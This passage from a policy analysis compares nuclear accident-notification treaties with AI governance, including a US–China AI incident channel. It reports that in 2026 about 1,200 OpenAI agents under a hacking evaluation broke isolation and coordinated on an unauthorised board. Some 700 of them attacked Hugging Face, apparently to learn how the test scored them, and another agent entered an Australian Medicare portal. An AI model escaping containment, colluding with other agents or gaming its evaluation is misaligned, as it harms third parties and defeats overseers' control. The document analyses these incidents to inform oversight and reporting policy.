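| Russian membership of the OECD agency | Mixed, including safety | Membership organisation | Continued | Suspended |

The form of an arrangement predicts its survival much better than its name. Both treaties survived both breaks, but the voluntary partnership and both aid programmes had mostly stopped by the end of 2022. A party to a treaty has a right to attend its meetings, and the IAEA hosts them, so no government has to invite its enemy. The Western European regulators, by contrast, could exclude Russia by not inviting it.

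Russia also had reasons to stay. *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order* (Grajewski, 2024) finds that Moscow strengthened its role in the international nuclear bodies after the invasion while disputing Western interpretations of their rules, both of which it can do only as a member.

The best evidence that the name mattered is the difference between the two aid programmes in 2014. Norway's work, which was labelled safety, outlasted most of the American security work by more than seven years. But the programmes differed in much more than their names. The Americans represented Russia's main military rival and wanted access to places that held material for nuclear weapons, while the Norwegians worked on nuclear waste dumps, icebreakers and power plants.

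The American programme was also shrinking before the break. The two countries had ended its work with the Russian defence ministry in 2013, and almost all the major equipment was in place by the time of the break, according to Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts. The United States was pulling back as well as Russia. In December 2014 Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million requested for securing material in Russia.

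Status probably mattered too. Matthew Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear security, told The World that Russia could no longer accept looking like a weak country that needed American help. Rosatom said it would resume cooperation only on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect". Russia had also helped the United States. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* reports that in the 1990s Russian experts found a fault in American software for tracking nuclear material that could have made some of it disappear from the records. A programme built on such exchanges might have been easier for Moscow to defend at home, whatever the two countries called it.

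The subject of security, unlike the word, does limit what states tell each other. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety answer nearly all the written questions they receive, although the convention's 2023 summary reports that some answers lacked technical substance. The security treaty has no comparable exchange. Its 2022 conference could go ahead partly because so little was required of the governments that attended.

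## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into other organizations' computer systems. These accidents did far less harm than Chernobyl, but in both cases the people affected depended on those responsible to tell them what had happened. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty that obliges a state to warn other states of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

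### Two break-ins and who knew about them

On 11 July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack continued until 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

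The incident was a safety failure at OpenAI but a security breach at Hugging Face, whose staff had to treat the intruder as a criminal until they learned otherwise.

In the earlier case, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The Australian government learned of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September, a longer delay than in the other case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
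|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent enters the Medicare portal | Not the Australian government |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI, which made this public later in the month |
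| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, publish reports | The public, in detail |
| 10 September | Australia learns of the Medicare case | The Australian government |

The twelve-week delay in the Medicare case could be due to slow discovery or slow reporting. If OpenAI found out only in September, its monitoring was poor, and a law requiring it to report incidents wouldn't have helped much, because it couldn't have reported what it hadn't noticed. If it knew much earlier, such a law would have helped. The Hugging Face case suggests that slow discovery is a problem, since OpenAI took about a week after the attack to find that its own agents were behind it.

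After Chernobyl, other countries could measure the fallout themselves. They have no comparable way to detect a runaway AI agent. The victim of a break-in may notice it but struggle to tell whether the intruder is an agent that escaped from a test, a criminal or a foreign army. Governments therefore depend on an honest warning even more than they did in 1986.

Governments also depend on private companies to tell them about AI accidents. The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl, so a treaty between states could bind the party that had the information. The American government could have warned Australia in June only if OpenAI had told it first. An international duty to report AI accidents would therefore require a national duty for developers to inform their own government.

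The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went better than the warning. OpenAI and two outside organisations published their reports about six weeks after the attack, whereas the Soviet delegation took four months to explain Chernobyl in Vienna. But METR's investigation was brief, and outside investigators of an accident inside a company usually rely on what the company shows them. The Soviet delegation also impressed its audience, even though it left out the role of the control rods in the accident.

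### Notification, review or control

Governments can respond to an accident by requiring whoever had it to warn the people at risk (notification), having outsiders examine what went wrong and whether the problem is fixed (review), or guarding the technology more closely and giving security officials more say over it (security control). After Chernobyl, governments concentrated on notification and, later, review.

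| Response | Country | What it provides | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | United States | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditors | Review |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | United States | Coordination under the director of national intelligence | Security control |
| Unit for rogue agents, 2026 Budget | United Kingdom | A government team for agents that get out of control | Mainly security control |
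| Parliamentary inquiry | Australia | Examination by members of parliament | Review |
| AI safety regulator, announced 10 November | Australia | Compulsory reports, evaluations and fines, if parliament agrees | Notification and review |
| Incident channel, September | United States and China | Warnings between the two governments | Notification |

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board safety committee. The president called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A good auditor might have noticed before July that OpenAI had failed to isolate its agents. But a company can ignore its auditor when a release is late, and an auditor's report to the board doesn't help a foreign government whose portal the company's agents have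 just entered.

Trump's choice of the director of national intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force shows a stronger preference for security. The choice makes some sense because intelligence agencies are good at working out who is behind a cyberattack, which a foreign government would want to know if it had just found an American AI agent in its network. But these agencies are also used to keeping such findings secret. With this appointment and the informal line from CAISSI's staff to the White House, an official American finding about an AI accident would pass through several people whose work depends on secrecy before anyone abroad heard of it.

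The British unit is harder to classify as safety or security. An agent that has escaped from its developer is a safety problem, but stopping it takes cyber security skills, so the unit's work will probably look like security whatever ministers call it. Its value will depend on how soon someone alerts it to an incident. So far, Burnham has proposed quick reporting only as a principle for the G20. Until Britain has its own reporting rule, a developer could have an incident there without telling the unit.

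Australia was the last of these countries to find out, but it has gone furthest in its response. Its parliament can publicly question why the government did not know for twelve weeks, and the planned regulator would receive reports of both attacks and unintended behaviour. Australia has come closest to applying the lesson of Chernobyl, though the rules are still only planned and would bind companies rather than other states.

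### What Washington and Beijing agreed

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official US–China dialogue on AI, the first in more than two years. The last had taken place in May 2024, under Biden. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, a member of China's AI safety association, found the gap remarkable given the number of incidents.

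The first new exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said it was part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", alongside tariffs and investment. According to the Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks.

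Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September each side published its own list of results. According to the American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes both items and gives the same month, but refers to a "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

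The two accounts differ on one point of fact. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua does not mention this agreement. Asked about it by a reporter, China's foreign ministry said that it valued the American position and respected the American wording, and that everyone could discuss the matter further as the technology developed, according to Beijing News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The ministry politely avoided either agreeing with the president or contradicting him, and China has continued to use the term "AI".

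Trump's stated reason for the term "super intelligence" is that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China can accept two names for the same dialogue. The American order gives the new term the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", so for now both names cover the same systems. The difference would matter if the two countries ever wrote down which events to report, because a Chinese official might then ask whether an ordinary chatbot counts as super intelligence.

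It probably matters more that finance and trade officials run the dialogue. They meet often, which gives AI a regular place on an agenda that both leaders care about. Neither country had to create a security forum and negotiate which military officers would attend. In the terms of securitization theory, both governments are treating part of a frightening subject as ordinary business. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could also stop the talks on accidents. The review meetings on reactor safety continued after Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly because they had their own treaty and agency.

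China does not want the bilateral dialogue to replace wider arrangements. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested more specific subjects, mentioning plans for responding to agents nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The first is about safety and the second about security, and nothing suggests that either side found it hard to discuss both.

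### A hotline or a duty to warn

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But a hotline lets a government that thinks it is under attack ask the other side what is going on, whereas a duty to warn requires the side that had the accident to speak first, even if nobody else has noticed.

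The case for a hotline is strong. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche imagines agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into the Australian portal. He thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A telephone call in the first hour might stop a government from retaliating for an accident. But the call would work only if the other side believed the caller, and a state that had attacked deliberately would also say that its agents had escaped.

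A government is more likely to be believed if it reports an incident before the other side discovers it. That argues for a duty to warn, and Bessent's language points towards one. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in the longer account carried by ChinaTechNews.com, he also said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the purpose of a hotline. The published texts leave open whether the channel would serve one of these purposes or both.

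The nuclear convention on early notification shows what they would have to settle.

| | Nuclear convention of 1986 | US–China channel, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | AI or SI "incidents", undefined |
| Content | What happened, when and where, then details that help limit the harm | Not public |
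| Deadline | "Forthwith" for the first notice, promptly for the details | Not public |
| Recipients | The states at risk and the IAEA | The other government, with no office named |
| Obligation | Binding on its parties | An agreement to establish a channel |
| Disputes | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out | Not public |

Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Before the November summit, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, raised similar questions with the news agency AFP: whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would staff the line on each side. China may not yet have decided who would staff its side, or may have kept it secret. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether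 senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, argued that China and the United States first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side kept silent. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian also argued that reporting is useful outside crises, because nobody can learn how such risks develop without a collection of past cases. The Chernobyl staff, for example, had never learned the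 cause of the Leningrad accident.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, about a week after it ended. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, OpenAI would have had to tell the American government, and an official there would have had to decide whether a break-in at a private company was serious enough to report to China. If so, the official would also have had to decide how much to say. A full account of how the agents got in would help the Chinese company fix the vulnerability but might also help Chinese hackers attack others. The first notice under the nuclear convention is a sensible model. An AI version could give the time of the attack, the systems affected, whether the agents are still active and whom to call, and leave technical staff to discuss how the agents got in.

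An AI incident could also be military. The US and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. This would give officers a line separate from the AI incident channel, though the two sides might disagree about which to use if an AI agent were found in a naval computer.

### The November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the new dialogue would advance there, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release. Such an exchange would be new, but Chinese officials can already read the Network's published advice on testing, so it would be useful mainly if it covered unpublished methods, which governments are least willing to share.

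The main result Bessent reported afterwards concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him telling CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This could prevent a disaster, but it doesn't cover reporting accidents. It also leaves open what counts as a major operation, and whether "involved" means that a person makes the decision or only approves a machine's recommendation.

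VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broader and vaguer than the American one. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". "Security" is probably a translation of *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", so he may have meant accidents as much as attacks. The two accounts are compatible, but a Chinese general who wanted to ignore the American one could truthfully say that his government had never published it.

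Whether the leaders' meeting counts as the exchange due by November depends on how that exchange is defined. In September, the Korea Times assumed that it would count. United Daily News later reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November, which they were preparing through the trade talks. On 24 November, the picture caption to an opinion article by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, on the Chinese news site Caixin, still gave the date of the next dialogue only as November. There seems to be no public account of whether the session went ahead as planned or what it produced. Neither government appears to have published terms for the channel or said that it is working.

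The talks have got this far despite the rivalry between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more room to approve the talks, though Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. If Chan is right, the channel depends partly on Trump believing that the United States is ahead, and Trump may become less willing to support it if a Chinese laboratory catches up.

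A well-designed US–China channel would still serve only those two countries. Even if it had existed in June, with a clear trigger and a one-hour deadline, it would not have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

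## Does a security framing make cooperation harder? The arguments

China and the United States agreed on an incident channel although each treats the other as a threat, while the American request to withhold new models affected the institute of a close ally. So security concerns don't necessarily end cooperation between states, but there are several more specific arguments that they damage it, and others that they help it.

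Most of these arguments concern how governments talk about AI and who directs the institutes, not the institutes' names.

### Secrecy and the sharing of faults

The argument about secrecy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fault in one company's model may well exist in others, so foreign developers need to hear about it.
2. Governments that treat a subject as a matter of security keep more information about it secret.
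3. Countries that treat AI in this way will therefore learn less from each other's accidents.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe hold a version of this view. They studied the attempts to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s and, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concluded that secrecy can badly damage both deliberation inside organisations and the trust that states need to cooperate. Secrecy can also make a rival look more dangerous than it is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, partly blames secrecy for Cold War panics such as the American fear of a "missile gap" and the Soviet fear of falling behind in biological weapons.

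The second premise fits the American center, which halted its public reports, but not the British institute, which kept publishing. Organisations also hide faults simply to avoid blame. The control rods at Chernobyl were clearly a safety matter, but the Soviet delegation still left them out of its account.

Belfield suggests limiting the harm through open debate inside secret projects, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. These measures might stop a government from deceiving itself, but foreign governments wouldn't learn about a fault through them. To share that information, states need to agree in advance on what they will report, as they did for nuclear accidents.

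### Naming an enemy

If officials describe AI as a contest with a rival, they will prefer measures that weaken the rival and distrust any that benefit both countries. For the United States, that rival is China, which develops some of the most capable models outside America. Describing AI as a security threat may therefore exclude China, the country whose cooperation matters most.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make this argument in their study of American texts. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They treated explicit talk of threats and calls for urgent action as signs of a threat framing, and attention to underlying causes and ordinary regulation as signs of a risk framing. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times.

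In President Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation made up 20.3% of the codes and militarization 1.6%. By contrast, in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.3% and militarization 10.7%. The commission mentioned China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from each body's purpose. They also considered whether it depends on the president, since most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term, but found the evidence inconclusive. If they are right about purpose, moving AI decisions from a measurement agency to the national cyber director should produce more talk of threats. But a commission on national security was bound to write about that subject, and counting words can't show whether such talk reduces cooperation.

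Talk of an AI race has attracted similar criticism. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed think "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though the term may fit military AI. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. In the same model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous to each other.

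*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and their supporters use the supposed race to justify lower safety standards for military AI. It also argues that lower standards could leave the United States weaker against China, since unreliable systems fail in use and give an adversary more ways to attack.

However, China was already absent from the Network in 2024, before any institute was renamed. It then agreed to the incident channel in 2026, when the American center's mandate contained many references to "adversaries". Hostile language evidently doesn't rule out an agreement with China, although it may limit what the two governments are willing to include.

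### Scientists and security agencies

One argument is that if security agencies take over AI testing from scientists, governments lose the people who find cooperation easiest. Scientists from different countries can compare methods and repeat each other's tests, and they come to trust one another's results, whereas security agencies restrict foreign contacts. Amos Toh's complaint about secrecy and executive discretion in Washington lends some support to this argument.

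Belfield describes the strictest security at many government facilities. Staff may need to be citizens, or even born in the country, and to have no close relatives in hostile states. They may need permission to attend a scientific conference abroad, and some work in cramped rooms without windows. He was writing about AI developers, who he thinks will need such protection against foreign spies, and he admits it would make recruitment harder. An AI institute with the same rules would struggle to take part in the Network's joint tests.

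Scientists are also more likely than government bodies to describe AI as a common danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most American technical organisations and experts in their sample wrote about threats to humanity, while government bodies usually wrote about threats to the nation. Exceptions included Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who presented the United States as the defender of the "free world" against China.

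Khlaaf and Myers West give a reason not to leave everything to experts. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. By this standard, a secret committee of security officials and a group of scientists at an AI company are both poor judges of what the public will accept.

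### Risks without an enemy

The Center for AI Policy feared that the renamed British institute would focus on security and neglect harms without a perpetrator. If governments stop working on such risks, cooperation would also suffer, because they would have nothing to share about them.

The fear has so far proved unfounded for loss of control, both in the British institute's work and in the American proposals for talks with China. One explanation, from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, is that states want to keep their monopoly on the use of force, which an AI system that nobody controls threatens as much as a terrorist group does.

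The fear was more justified for harms to individuals. The British institute dropped bias from its work, and the American center's mandate never included it. Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk helps explain why. Societal risk concerns events that kill many people at once, while individual risk concerns the yearly chance that a particular person dies. He observed that military organisations and autocratic governments give too much weight to societal risk. A model that gives poorer teenagers worse career advice harms many people a little and doesn't endanger the state, so a security body will easily overlook it.

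### Money, secrets and attention

The simplest argument for a security framing is that it should give a safety institute more money and better tests, and so make it a more useful partner for other countries. Governments fund security more readily than most other things, and leaders listen to warnings about it. Testing whether AI can help someone build a weapon also requires classified knowledge.

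In early 2025, when the administration reportedly planned to dismiss 500 NIST employees, Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* used this kind of argument to defend the institute. It argued that a serious AI accident would turn the public against the technology and let China overtake the United States.

The article cites statistics linking the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear power plants. The accidents may not explain all of the decline, since reactors are also expensive, but the industry had reason to fear them. The article also calls for a central federal system for reporting AI incidents, a typical safety measure.

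The American institute survived, but its regular budget didn't grow. The British institute was far better funded under both of its names. Leaders' attention brought benefits, but it also led other offices in Washington to take over decisions about the most dangerous models. Classified knowledge improves a country's own tests, but the country can share the results with few others. The security framing therefore helps a national institute more than it helps cooperation.

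### A common enemy

A better argument for cooperation is that terrorists, criminals and uncontrolled AI endanger every state, including rivals. A government that protects itself against them also protects other countries. Once several governments have done this, they have a reason to agree on the parts of the problem that none can solve alone.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept this argument, although they prefer the language of risk. A state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or make sellers of synthetic DNA check orders more carefully. Either step would make other countries safer too. States ended their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons. Even a measure aimed at a rival can help everyone. If the American government made companies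 protect their models from Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

Belfield builds four institutions on these concerns:

- Governments would require risk assessments, strong protection against theft and independent tests for the largest models.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor whether countries follow them.
- Only countries with rules certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips.
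- The United States and its allies would develop the most powerful models together with private companies.

Belfield thinks there is already a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states that advanced AI could threaten their security. He may be right, but states that agree on a danger can still disagree about who should control the technology. An agency that sets common standards would need China, while the allied project would leave it out and the chip agreement would put pressure on it. Belfield replies that a joint project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because a surprise attack would be harder to prepare in secret with many allies involved. The partners could also show China edited test results. This became harder to believe in September 2026, when Washington objected even to a British institute seeing new models early.

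In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

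In a 2023 thesis cited by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Nathan Sears found a similar pattern in attempts at macrosecuritization, which means presenting a danger as a threat to all humanity. Major powers may agree when the discussion is mainly about humanity's survival, but when it is mainly about national security, rivalry pushes each of them to put its own power first. Sears regards this as the main reason such attempts have failed. Buzan and Wæver add that a state can define itself against other states, while humanity has no obvious outsider.

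### Does the name matter at all?

If rivalry explains why appeals to humanity fail, it may also explain the security language. Governments that distrust each other share less and talk more about security, so the language and the lack of cooperation could appear together without one causing the other.

Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of the nuclear treaty gives this view some support, since it is based on interests and hardly on language. The Center for AI Policy took a related position when it told American officials not to waste time on naming. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells only partly agree. They think the effects of securitization depend less on whether a government wants to protect the nation or humanity than on how it describes the threat and what measures it takes.

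Rivalry and security language usually increase together, so more examples of hostile states failing to cooperate won't settle whether the language itself makes cooperation harder. Cases where only the rivalry or only the language changes would be more useful evidence.

| Evidence | If the framing does harm | If rivalry drives both |
|---|---|---|
| A government adopts security language while its rivalries stay the same | It soon shares less | It shares about as much as before |
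| A rivalry eases but the security language remains | Sharing stays low | Sharing recovers |
| Officials record why they withheld a test result | They cite the institute's security mandate | They cite what a rival could gain |

The British renaming is closest to the situation in the first row, and the institute kept publishing and testing with the same main partners. This suggests that rivalry matters more than the name. But the change in language was mild, and these partners were mostly allies who had little reason to worry about it.

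The American case is harder to judge. CAISI got its security mandate in June 2025 but stopped its public reports on models only a year later, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. The delay suggests that the model's abilities mattered more than the mandate, though the mandate made it easier for security officials to claim the right to decide what CAISI published. Their written reasons for the halt would help show how much each mattered.

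### "Safety" had changed its meaning too

Some critics of the security framing assume that "safety" had a well-defined meaning before the institutes dropped the word. Khlaaf and Myers West dispute this. They accuse AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones under the same names.

In safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that limit. Starr proposed, for instance, that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk that people accept in daily life. Engineers also use four levels for how reliable a protective system must be, ranging from failing at most 10% of the times it is needed to at most 0.01%.

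A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize Google DeepMind for using safety cases to help set its targets. They argue that the targets should come from the accepted level of risk, and that the safety case should show that the system meets them. Other developers propose to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining that term or giving a number.

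Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a model's general abilities, an approach they attribute to the British institute among others. They contrast this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and there is no test for vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles, they argue, is weak evidence of whether it is safe to use in a command centre.

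The Network's third joint test illustrates their point about thresholds. The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, but there was no agreed pass mark. Even the lowest engineering level would require at least 90%. The comparison is rough because not every failure was harmful, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable before an agent handles people's money.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss as speculation the idea that models might act against their developers' wishes. They wrote in 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such incidents make it more important to set limits that engineers can check, and bringing back the word "safety" wouldn't create those limits.

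They also suggest that the looser meaning made safety easier to dismiss. Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as "reliable power plants". Those plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering. Politicians who associate the word "safety" with speculation about future machines can abandon it without noticing that they depend on the older kind of safety every day.

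### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which policies failed, and reminds governments that people once took very ambitious plans seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

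Belfield answers the point about software by looking at how companies train the largest models. Training requires enormous data centres and special chips, and many steps of the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, the nuclear goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Having so few suppliers makes it easier to control who can build a powerful model, but it helps less with accidents such as the break-ins of 2026, which happened after the agents had been built.

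Many proposals also conflate different kinds of nuclear cooperation. Belfield compares the standards of his International AI Agency with IAEA safeguards, which he describes as checking the safety and security of nuclear plants. But safeguards inspectors check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons, while cooperation on reactor safety relies on reports and questions. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" therefore has to say which part of the agency's work they mean.

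Hatz barely discusses the conventions adopted after Chernobyl in her review. The closest work she covers is Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. For AI, this is a reason to start with incident reports, which require less trust than opening a model to foreign testers.

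A more serious difference is that governments could leave weapons out of talks on reactor safety, but the same AI model can help a student with chemistry and a soldier with a cyberattack. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, argues that states will need better ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones before they can verify an agreement. Without them, military secrets will continue to hinder safety talks about general-purpose models.

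The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) borrows from the nuclear conventions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors include staff from the three member organizations of China's AI safety association that test models. They propose a platform under the United Nations that would draw on the peer reviews of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They also want countries to warn each other about dangerous models, following the convention on early notification, and to classify AI risks on a common scale like the one used for nuclear accidents.

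The scale may be the most practical of these ideas. The proposal cites a count of recorded AI incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, or over 20 a day. Very few of these can warrant a call between governments, so officials need a simple way to pick out the serious ones.

Other parts go much further than anything governments accepted after Chernobyl. They would let countries act together in an emergency to suspend dangerous research, stop the release of a model or freeze funds. A state that won't let foreigners inspect its reactors is unlikely to let them stop its AI research, and the current American administration opposes worldwide regulation. The contributors themselves say that governments can't simply copy existing institutions.

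The nuclear conventions depend on an operator that can notice an accident and a government that knows who the operator is. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented computers, there may be no operator that either government could identify, let alone require to report an accident.
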